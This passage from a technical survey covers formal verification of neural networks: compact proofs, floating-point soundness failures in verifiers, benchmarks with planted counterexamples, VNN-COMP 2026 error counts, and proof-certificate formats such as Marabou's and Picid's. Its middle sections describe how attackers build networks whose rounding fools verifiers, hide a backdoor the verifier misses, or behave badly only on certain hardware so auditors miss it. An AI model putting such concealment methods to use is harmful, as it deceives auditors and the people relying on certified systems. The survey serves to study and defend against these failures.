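Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified description matched the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare rival accounts of networks trained on algebraic operations, and its own account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how a ReLU layer, which earlier work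 had left unexplained, helps to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is the part of the computation that nobody understands. A proof must allow for the small errors in an explanation combining in the worst possible way, even if in practice they mostly cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove fell to almost zero.

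People also had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, which describes a model's activations at many layers using a single set of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

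The proof approximates each neuron using only the feature that affects it most, which is one source of error because several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised the strongest feature's average share from 30 to 80 percent, but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations about 20 percent worse. Errors can still grow from layer to layer. If each layer can double an error, an error of 0.01 in the first layer could exceed 10 after ten more layers.

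## Tests that caught verifiers giving wrong answers

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still return a false unsat because of a bug in its code or rounding errors. Most verifiers model the network in real arithmetic but compute in floating point, and the deployed network has its own rounding errors.

### How the order of operations changes a result

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, about 16 decimal ones, so near 10^20 neighbouring numbers are 16,384 apart. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give a sum that comes out differently in two orders:

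- 10^20 + 2020 - 10^20 = 0, because 10^20 + 2020 rounds back to 10^20
- 10^20 - 10^20 + 2020 = 2020

In real arithmetic, the answer is 2020 either way. Every neuron computes a sum like this, often with hundreds of terms, and the network's file doesn't specify the order. Software libraries use whatever order suits the hardware, and some fast methods for convolutional layers completely rearrange the arithmetic. The commercial solvers inside MILP verifiers also reorder operations, in ways their makers keep secret.

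The verifier's own rounding can therefore make it wrong about the real-valued network, and even a correct result about that network may not hold for the deployed one. For example, a verifier that adds in the second order correctly proves that the sum exceeds 1,000, but a device that adds in the first order outputs 0.

### Inputs and networks built to mislead verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier. They trained one network on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, and for each took 32 images that MIPVerify had reported as robust. They dimmed each image almost to the point where MIPVerify stopped reporting it as robust, then searched for a nearby image that the network, when run, labelled differently because of rounding.

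They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a machine learning library, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. A fast method with unusually large rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

All of these failures lie extremely close to the boundary between robust and non-robust, so an ordinary test image is much less likely to be affected. Looser bounds also give some verifiers accidental protection. CROWN, the bound propagation method that α,β-CROWN extends, verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. When Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they made CROWN give a wrong answer. CROWN merges layers whose neurons are always active, and the merged weights round differently from the separate layers that actually run. They found adversarial inputs for this network with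 all five PyTorch methods.

Zombori and colleagues also assumed that the attacker supplies the network. In their design, one neuron's output depends on two huge numbers cancelling. The network adds the terms in an order that gives the right value, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses that value and treats the output as always 0. MIPVerify therefore misses a whole region of inputs that the network puts in the other class, a much larger error than a slight shift in a boundary. The researchers tested 8,500 versions of the network with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

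Such large weights are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. All three solvers gave wrong answers on the disguised networks every time, except at the smallest setting, where they were wrong 92 to 99 percent of the time. The same method hid a backdoor in a digit classifier, and the verifier missed it completely. A very small perturbation of the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

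A verifier can avoid errors of this kind by tracking its own rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues showed that this isn't enough to protect a deployed network. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. The bad behaviour doesn't appear when the network is computed in exact real arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the attack, including ones whose bounds on the real-valued network were correct. An auditor who tests such a network on a computer that doesn't trigger the bad behaviour will also miss it.

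A verifier that has been proved correct can still give wrong answers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a robustness certifier that its developers had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. For example, if the gap is 3 and L is 5, changing the input by 0.3 can reduce the gap by at most 1.5, so the label can't change.

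On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search among real images found none at the usual radii. Murray then altered the weights so that large values appear inside the network and cancel out. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3 percent accurate, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 2.5 percent of the certificates were false on a network for clothing images, and at least 7.9 percent were false on one for colour photographs.

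These attacks suggest that rounding matters a great deal when the developer wants to deceive the auditor, but rarely for an honestly trained network with a comfortable margin.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Ordinary bugs in verifiers are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult queries. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in the vision transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, so nothing in the results contradicted it. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

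Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give this story as their reason for building a benchmark with counterexamples planted in advance. Verifiers usually try a quick attack before starting a proof, so the planted points have to be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to misclassify the planted points, but only by a narrow margin, because attacks find large errors more easily. The network also had to resist attacks everywhere else, which conflicted with the first aim. After training, they discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find.

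Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. They mixed in ordinary queries so that developers couldn't assume the answer was always sat. The benchmark revealed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

A version of SoundnessBench is now part of VNN-COMP. In 2025 all of its queries had counterexamples, so, as Kaulen and colleagues note, any unsat answer probably meant a bug. In 2026 it had 60 queries, and tools could prove some of them. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The best tools can therefore find many of the planted counterexamples, which somewhat weakens the test, because a tool that finds one early never runs the proof code that might contain a bug.

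The SAT ReLU benchmark, also in VNN-COMP, has known answers because its networks are built from 3-SAT formulas whose satisfiability is known. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables, and translated each into a network with one hidden layer. The first output reaches 1 only if the formula is true. The second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which excludes the fractional inputs that invalidated the original hardness proof. Four tools answered all 100 queries correctly in 2026.

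*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs difficult queries whose answer is known to be unsat. One construction uses the fact that ReLU(s + 0.5) - ReLU(s) is never negative. If s can be anything from -1 to 1, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a lower bound of 0 - 1 = -1. Adding many such pairs makes the total bound very loose, although proving that the sum is never negative takes one line. Another construction puts a layer in front of the network that maps every allowed input to the same point, so the answer is obvious however large the rest of the network is.

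With these queries, Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug. A query whose right answer is unsat can expose false counterexamples and show which proofs a tool fails to find, but it can't expose a false unsat, which is the more dangerous error. One of the constructions uses a MILP solver to compute how far an input can change before the network's label changes, then sets the radius just below that distance. The expected answers to those queries depend on the accuracy of a program much like the ones under test.

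A tool can also test itself while it runs. ACT evaluates the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall within the bounds it has computed. If it had computed that b1 in the example network is never below -1.5, the input x1 = x2 = -1 would reveal the error, because it gives b1 = -2. This check is fast but can miss an error that affects only a few inputs.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested software verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. These tools analyse a program's source code, including its floating-point operations, so in principle they can check a network exactly as it runs. The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, consists of 912 verification problems written as C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues knew every answer in advance, in some cases because they had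 tried every possible input.

One program computes the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it does:

- x = 15 gives 0.9375
- x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994

The cause is the addition in the denominator. Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the sum 16.00000286 rounds up to 16.00000381 and the quotient comes out too small. A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic would prove a property that the program violates.

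On average, the eight software verifiers gave the correct answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Giving the verifiers explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made no visible difference. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of the tools between 2023 and 2024, so publishing such tests seems to help.

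### Errors in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 counted every answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The last column below gives these errors as a share of errors plus accepted answers.

| Tool | Accepted answers | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
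| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since the organisers accepted 254 proofs from Agate but no counterexamples. On the sentence benchmark safeNLP, where 662 queries have known counterexamples, Agate received 661 penalties.

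The other totals are harder to interpret because they don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, which are much easier to catch. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP and the other 8 on SoundnessBench, and nnenum made 54 of its 58 on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

Five tools had no recorded errors, including PyRAT and the largely AI-written Vibecheck. A clean record alone is weak evidence of soundness, because an unsat answer counts as wrong only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, bases its unsat answers only on sampling, but it received credit for nine proved properties on the image generator benchmark, more than any other tool, along with two penalties. Vibecheck's results on queries designed to catch errors are better evidence. It answered all 100 SAT ReLU queries and 53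 of the 60 SoundnessBench queries without a penalty.

Even on SAT ReLU, the organisers didn't yet score tools against the known answers, though Ladner and colleagues say they will explore doing so.

The example network shows why the organisers tightened the rule on counterexamples. Suppose the query is whether y can reach 2.00005. The largest possible output is 2, so the correct answer is unsat. If the checker allowed inputs to exceed their limits by 0.0001, a tool could submit x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, which give y = 2.0002, and the checker would wrongly accept this as a counterexample to a true property.

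Under the 2026 rule, the organisers would reject x1 = 1.0001. The input x1 = 1 is allowed, but the output the organisers compute for it misses the threshold by 0.00005. This is within the output tolerance, so the tool earns full points for answering sat, and a tool that answered unsat loses no points.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. The rule also uses one particular floating-point computation to decide a property that most verifiers interpret in real arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid in one environment and invalid in another.

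### Accounting for rounding, and what it costs

The simplest precaution is to verify a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, for example by proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because an attacker can design a network whose rounding errors are much larger than the safety margin. The precaution is probably still worthwhile for an honest developer, since it would remove most of the borderline cases that Jia and Rinard's first attack exploited.

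Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's rounding errors. Exact MILP solvers exist, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they would be fast enough for networks. The verifier would also have to compute every neuron's bounds exactly before calling the solver. Certificates could also catch errors in the verifier's reasoning. Neither remedy guarantees the verifier's result for the deployed network unless that network also uses exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that does.

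Directed rounding is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. For 10^20 + 2020 - 10^20, this gives a range from 0 to 16,384, which contains both the real answer and the rounded one but is too wide to prove that the result exceeds 1,000. If the verifier added the terms in a different order from the network, its range would also fail to cover the deployed network's result. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their guarantees cover. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness on a CPU, but the tool also uses a GPU for larger networks.

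Directed rounding can make a verifier almost useless at low precision. Murray tested ERAN, a verifier that uses directed rounding, on five image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic. ERAN could certify almost nothing on four of them, because its allowance for rounding used up nearly all the margin.

Murray's own certifier adds a bound on rounding error to the Lipschitz test. It computes how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the gap between classes to exceed this amount plus L times the radius. In the earlier example, with a gap of 3 and a possible reduction of 1.5, the certifier approves the input if rounding can change the gap by at most 0.01, but rejects it if rounding can change the gap by 2. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found on the manipulated networks.

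The check takes milliseconds per input on a CPU, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 records. It only slightly reduced the share of inputs that were both correctly classified and certified, except on the colour photograph network, where the drop was larger. Measuring that network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and global Lipschitz constants are usually too loose to be useful unless training keeps them small. Murray checked the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates.

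Bit-exact methods model every floating-point operation and would give the strongest guarantee. SMT solvers can represent these operations in principle, but the ones people use for networks work with approximate arithmetic because it is faster. The software verifiers Manino and colleagues tested aim for exactness, but they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Changing the network may be easier than modelling its rounding errors. Suppose every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and rounding errors stay below 0.005. If the computed sum is 0.3137, the correct sum must be 0.31, so rounding to the nearest hundredth removes the error. Jia and Rinard propose quantizing networks coarsely enough for this to work on any hardware. Binarized networks, which solvers already verify without rounding errors, are the extreme case. But coarse networks are harder to train, and exact arithmetic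 doesn't shrink the solver's search.

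## Producing and checking certificates for networks

Testing a verifier gives only weak evidence that any particular unsat answer is correct, whereas a certificate supports that specific answer. For ReLU networks, a certificate usually follows the solver's search tree. It lists the case splits and, in most formats, gives a reason why the closed case at each leaf contains no counterexample.

### The Farkas lemma

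A leaf can usually be ruled out because its linear constraints contradict each other, and the Farkas lemma provides a short way to prove that they do. In 2022, Isac and colleagues adapted the lemma to the form in which verifiers store their constraints.

Suppose some variables v1, ..., vn satisfy several linear equations with 0 on the right-hand side, and each vi lies between limits li and ui. We can multiply each equation by any number and add the results to get one equation, c1 × v1 + ... + cn × vn = 0. The largest value M that its left-hand side can take within the limits is the sum of ci × ui over the positive ci, plus the sum of ci × li over the negative ci. By the lemma, the constraints have no solution if and only if some choice of multipliers makes M negative.

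The "if" direction is easy to prove. The left-hand side would equal 0 at any solution, but it can't exceed M, which is negative, so there is no solution.

The other direction guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. A solver can therefore always supply a certificate, though checking one doesn't rely on this fact. The simplex method finds the multipliers as it runs, because every equation it works with is a combination of the original ones. When it reaches an equation that can't hold within the variables' limits, the multipliers that produced that equation are the certificate.

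*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses a version for inequalities. Each inequality is multiplied by a nonnegative number, and the results must add up to a contradiction in which all the variables cancel. For example, multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 and adding it to -2 × x1 ≤ -2.5 gives 0 ≤ -0.5. With d variables, a certificate never needs more than d + 1 of the inequalities.

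Rounding affects the two versions differently. In Gokavarapu's version, a tiny error in a multiplier stops the variables from cancelling, so the solver has to export exact fractions. In the version with limits, any multipliers give a valid equation, and a small error changes M only slightly. The proof still works if M stays negative and the checker computes it accurately.

### A certificate for the example network

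The example network has three equations:

- e1: x1 + x2 - b1 = 0
- e2: x1 - x2 - b2 = 0
- e3: f1 + f2 - y = 0

The inputs lie between -1 and 1, and the negated property is y ≥ 2.5. Assuming that the first neuron is active adds e4: b1 - f1 = 0, and assuming that the second is active adds e5: b2 - f2 = 0. Assuming that a neuron is inactive sets its output's upper limit to 0. The proof tree has three leaves, and every multiplier is 1:

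- **f1 inactive:** e3 alone is f1 + f2 - y = 0. The left-hand side is at most 0 + 2 - 2.5 = -0.5.
- **f1 active:**
  - **f2 active:** adding all five equations gives 2 × x1 - y = 0. The left-hand side is at most 2 - 2.5 = -0.5.
  - **f2 inactive:** adding e1, e3 and e4 gives x1 + x2 + f2 - y = 0. The left-hand side is at most 1 + 1 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5.

The second leaf is the earlier argument that y = 2 × x1 ≤ 2 when both neurons are active, now in a form that a program can check by addition.

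### Bounds derived through a ReLU

The first leaf uses the bound f2 ≤ 2, which isn't part of the query. The solver derives it from e2, which gives b2 = x1 - x2, so b2 is at most 2. Then f2 is also at most 2, because a ReLU's output can't exceed a positive upper bound on its input.

No combination of the equations justifies the second step, so the certificate records it as a lemma. A lemma consists of the multipliers that prove the bound on b2 and the name of the rule that turns it into a bound on f2. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Isac and colleagues' list has five, for a ReLU with input b and output f:

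- a positive lower limit on f is also a lower limit on b
- a positive lower limit on b is also a lower limit on f
- any upper limit on f is also an upper limit on b
- if b is never positive, f is 0
- a positive upper limit on b is also an upper limit on f

Without the lemma, the solver would have to split the first case on f2, and the tree would have four leaves.

A bound can depend on thousands of earlier bounds, and storing all of them would take too much memory. Instead, the solver stores one list of multipliers for each bound. Combining the equations with these multipliers proves it directly from the bounds set by the query, splits and lemmas. For example, when f1 is active, e1 gives b1 ≤ 2, and e4 then gives f1 ≤ 2. Adding e1 and e4 gives x1 + x2 - f1 = 0, which proves f1 ≤ 2 without the bound on b1.

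A program can check a certificate without search or division. It first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query. It then walks through the tree and confirms that each split covers both states of one neuron, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that M is negative at each leaf.

### Marabou's proofs

Isac and colleagues built this method into Marabou and tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof.

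The checker rejected only 77 leaves, so more than 99.99 percent had a correct proof. But a single rejected leaf creates a gap in the certificate, so only 97 of the 113 certificates (86 percent) passed in full. Most of the others had just a few rejected leaves, but one query, which was probably numerically unstable, had many.

Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 rejected leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which proved in less than 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore correct despite the errors in its proofs. cvc5 is far too slow to verify these networks by itself, but it can repair small parts of a proof, which suggests using it alongside a verifier like Marabou.

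Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7 percent on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the query. However, the proof system didn't yet support all of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, so the researchers switched off the unsupported ones. The 5.7 percent probably doesn't include the time lost by running without those methods. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, so the certificate doesn't cover the simplification.

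### Making proofs smaller

Marabou records all lemmas as it derives them, although many never contribute to a contradiction. In 2025, Isac and colleagues introduced two ways to remove the unnecessary ones.

Their first method traces dependencies backwards from each leaf. In the combined equation, a variable with a positive coefficient contributes its upper limit, and one with a negative coefficient its lower limit. The algorithm finds the lemmas that produced those limits, then the lemmas on which those depended, and so on. It deletes any lemma that this search never reaches.

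The second method uses the fact that M is often well below zero. Suppose the solver for the example network started with a rough limit of f2 ≤ 4, and the query was y ≥ 5. With f1 inactive and the lemma f2 ≤ 2, M is 0 + 2 - 5 = -3. Without the lemma, M is 0 + 4 - 5 = -1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. For the query y ≥ 2.5, removing the lemma would raise M from -0.5 to 1.5, so it has to stay. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effect on M first, to remove as many as possible from each leaf.

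The table shows the effect of using both methods together. Proof size is the average number of multiplier lists, one for each leaf or lemma.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s | +11% |
| Cersyve: controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s | +7% |
| CORA: digit classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +24% |
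| MaxLeaky: other activations | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | -2% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | +5% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +2% |

On every benchmark except ACAS Xu, proofs became 37 to 82 percent smaller and took 29 to 84 percent less time to check. On ACAS Xu, checking time fell by 88 percent. The CORA network has 1,750 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Its proofs contained fewer but longer lists, which probably explains why they took so much longer to check. Before minimisation, checking a CORA proof took longer than verifying the property.

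Smaller proofs also let Marabou prove more properties. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a five-hour limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 properties. Tracing dependencies alone prevented all 57 memory failures and raised the number of properties proved to 107, although 29 queries then timed out. Adding the second method reduced the number proved to 104. Tracing dependencies, the simpler method, also accounted for most of the reduction in proof size, so it may be the better choice when memory is limited.

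### Proofs about a simplified network

Some verifiers save time by proving the property for a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Marabou's certificates can't express this argument, because the smaller network has different equations.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part proves the property for a smaller network that abstracts the original, and the other proves that the smaller network's outputs cover the original's.

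In the example network, suppose x1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.4 and 1. Then b2 is at most 0.1, so f2 lies between 0 and 0.1. The smaller network drops the second neuron and computes y = f1 + p, where p can be any number from 0 to 0.1. Since f1 is at most 1.5, y is at most 1.6, which proves y < 2.5. The checker confirms that f2 always lies in the range allowed for p, and then checks an ordinary proof for the one-neuron network.

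Elboher and colleagues describe how this would work with CORA, which merges neurons with similar ranges, and Marabou, which would prove the property for the merged network. Any fast verifier could first search for a suitable smaller network, restoring some detail after each false counterexample, as in Pulina and Tacchella's method. Marabou would produce a proof only after this search succeeded.

The paper describes work in progress that has not been implemented. Its prediction of smaller proofs is plausible when many neurons can be merged, but merging also loosens the bounds, which could lead to more case splits.

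### Activation pattern trees

Marabou's certificates depend on how it handles linear constraints, so a verifier based on bound propagation can't easily produce them. Duong and colleagues designed a format for any verifier that splits on neurons. It records only which neurons are active or inactive at each leaf and leaves out the reason for the contradiction. For the example network, this certificate consists of three lines:

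- b1 < 0
- b1 ≥ 0 and b2 ≥ 0
- b1 ≥ 0 and b2 < 0

The checker, APTPchecker, has to find the contradictions itself. It checks that the lines cover every case, then builds the MILP encoding of the network and the negated property. For each line, it fixes the listed neurons and uses Gurobi to check that no solution exists. For the first line, for example, it fixes the first neuron as inactive and leaves the second undecided.

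The certificate can be very short because the checker does more of the computation. In the extreme case, a certificate with no splits would be valid for every true property, but the checker would have to verify the whole network from scratch. The theoretical limit on certificate length assumes a checker that runs in polynomial time, so it doesn't apply here.

Duong and colleagues tested 16 networks on 25 local robustness properties each. Eight were convolutional, with 320 to 3,920 neurons, and eight were fully connected, with 64 to 3,072 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. They counted a problem as solved if verifying it and then writing and checking the certificate took at most 1,000 seconds in total.

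| Networks | Problems | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |

Much of this difference comes from the verifiers, because NeuralSAT is far faster than Marabou on networks of this size. The problems may also favour fast verifiers. All 400 properties were known to hold, so some verifier must already have proved them, and one of the four configurations tested could verify them all. Duong and colleagues left out ACAS Xu because fast verifiers can settle its queries without splitting on neurons, so the results don't show how the two kinds of certificate compare on ACAS Xu.

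They also adapted α,β-CROWN to write certificates in this format. Across two configurations each of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the checker accepted 93.7 to 99.4 percent of the certificates within the time limit. In the best configurations, NeuralSAT's trees averaged 95 leaves, with about 601 unstable neurons per problem, while α,β-CROWN's averaged 230 leaves, with about 414 unstable neurons. A verifier could therefore split more often to make each leaf easier to check, and a computer with many processors could check the leaves in parallel.

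The checker also tightens the limits on each neuron before calling Gurobi, which reduces its work by leaving fewer neurons unstable. This increased the number of problems solved by 36 percent. After closing a leaf, the checker can also try to close the parent case. If it succeeds, it doesn't need to check the neighbouring leaf. Together, the two methods increased the number of problems solved by 46 percent.

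With these additions, APTPchecker is close to being a small verifier. It has only 800 lines of code, but it relies on Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Duong and colleagues assume in their correctness argument that Gurobi is right, and they suggest using several solvers to guard against its errors. They tested a simplified version of the checker with CrossHair, a tool that explores many possible paths through a program, but they replaced the Gurobi call with a simple stand-in. The test is therefore evidence for the checker's logic but not for the arithmetic at the leaves.

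### Picid

Picid combines detailed proofs like Marabou's with a clause-learning search like NeuralSAT's. The SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses which neurons are active, a version of Marabou checks the linear constraints, and the Farkas multipliers determine which choices go into each learned clause.

The three leaves of the example tree give three clauses:

- f1 is active
- f1 is inactive or f2 is inactive
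- f1 is inactive or f2 is active

The last two together imply that f1 is inactive, which contradicts the first. This argument replaces the tree. If the solver had also split on a third neuron, but the limits from that split all had zero multipliers, the clause would omit that neuron and rule out both branches of the split at once.

Isac and colleagues write Picid's proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers that several existing checkers can read. Alethe requires a multiplier for every limit as well as for every equation. When both neurons are active, the combined equation is 2 × x1 - y = 0. The Alethe version adds the limit 1 - x1 ≥ 0 with multiplier 2 and the limit y - 2.5 ≥ 0 with multiplier 1. The left-hand sides then add up to (2 × x1 - y) + 2 × (1 - x1) + (y - 2.5) = -0.5, which is a contradiction because none of the three parts can be negative. Picid does this translation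 in exact arithmetic.

The bounds derived through a ReLU become logical steps in the proof, which assumes that each neuron is either active or inactive. If b ≥ 1, the neuron can't be inactive, so it is active and f equals b. The paper's example assumes that *exactly* one of the two cases holds, which is slightly wrong because both hold when b = 0. The derivation shown needs only at least one to hold.

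Before writing each list of multipliers, Picid checks whether the list gives a contradiction. If it doesn't because of rounding errors, Picid marks that step as a hole, meaning the proof doesn't justify it. A user can then give just that step to a more precise solver.

The next table compares Picid with Marabou's own search, which Isac and colleagues adapted to write Alethe proofs too. Both ran on one processor core, with a limit of 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and the digit classifiers, and 30 minutes for the others. Average times cover only queries that every version solved.

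| Benchmark | Neurons | Queries | Proved, Marabou | Proved, Picid | Time per proof, Marabou | Time per proof, Picid | Checking, Picid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 84 | 98 | 647 s | 256 s | 173 s |
| Cersyve | 64-198 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 253 s | 90 s | 80 s |
| safeNLP | 128 | 1,080 | 204 | 249 | 115 s | 19 s | 50 s |
| Digit classifiers | 512-1,024 | 540 | 166 | 212 | 336 s | 58 s | 9 s |

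Picid proved more properties than Marabou on every benchmark, and did so 2.5 to 6 times faster. It was less consistent at finding counterexamples, and found 30 on the digit classifiers to Marabou's 37. The 540 digit queries come from 60 robustness properties, because Picid can't yet handle "any other label" as one query and needs one for each of the nine wrong digits.

Running Picid on 16 cores raised the number of ACAS Xu proofs to 109. Checking then took almost twice as long, probably because the cores worked separately and proved some of the same facts more than once.

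An independent program, Carcara, checked the proofs in exact arithmetic. For the single-core version of Picid, Carcara accepted 510 of the 514 proofs that it finished checking, or 99.2 percent. Three others had holes and one was invalid. These figures come from the table by Isac and colleagues, who nevertheless state that over 99.9 percent of the proofs were valid. Picid answered unsat 568 times, and the remaining 54 answers had no checked proof, either because Picid settled the query before it started recording or because Carcara ran out of time or memory. About 90 percent of the unsat answers came with a complete, accepted proof.

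One of the proofs with holes was for a wrong answer. Picid answered unsat on a Cersyve query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The holes marked the parts of the search where Picid could have missed the counterexample. An auditor who required a proof without holes would have rejected the answer and known where to look for the error, even though the answer alone gave no reason for doubt.

### Detail, checking cost and scale

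The formats differ mainly in how much reasoning they leave to the checker.

| Format | Recorded for each leaf or clause | Checker's work | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Multipliers and lemmas | Adds equations and compares numbers | 1,750 neurons |
| Activation pattern tree | States of the split neurons | Solves a MILP problem | 3,920 neurons |
| Picid | Multipliers, lemmas and logical steps in Alethe | Confirms each step in exact arithmetic | 1,024 neurons |
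| Two-part proof for a simplified network | Proof for the smaller network, and proof that it covers the original | Checks both parts | None yet |

Detailed proofs take much more space than activation pattern trees. Even after minimisation, an average ACAS Xu proof had 52,890 lists of multipliers, each with at least 300 entries, or over 15 million entries in total, though many can be zero. An activation pattern tree needs only a short line for each leaf, but checking that line takes exponential time in the worst case.

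The sizes of the largest networks in the table don't rank the methods fairly, because the teams used different problems, time limits and hardware. Isac and colleagues expected NeuralSAT to outperform Picid while producing less detailed proofs, but technical problems prevented them from testing NeuralSAT's proofs. As a result, no direct comparison of the two kinds of certificate on the same queries shows how much the extra detail reduces speed.

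Duong and colleagues suggest that developers use the fastest verification method during development and switch to one that produces convenient proofs once all the properties hold. The slower, proof-producing method then needs to run only on the final network.

### The gap to the fastest verifiers

Picid is still far behind the best verifiers that don't have to produce a proof. The next table compares its single-core results with α,β-CROWN's in VNN-COMP 2026.

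| Benchmark | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by Picid | Picid's proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 of 186 | 98 of 180 | 97 |
| safeNLP | 418 of 1,080 | 249 of 1,080 | 203 |

On ACAS Xu, the time limit per query was less than two minutes for α,β-CROWN and 90 minutes for Picid. α,β-CROWN also ran on a GPU, so the gap reflects more than the extra time needed to produce proofs. Even so, the ACAS Xu networks have at most 300 neurons, while α,β-CROWN can verify some networks with millions of parameters.

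Activation pattern trees narrow the gap because they work with the fastest verifiers, but they don't yet cover everything those verifiers can do. APTPchecker supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it can't check results for the competition's vision transformers. The trees record only splits on neurons, so they leave out divisions of the input region, which are often the quicker way to verify a network with few inputs.

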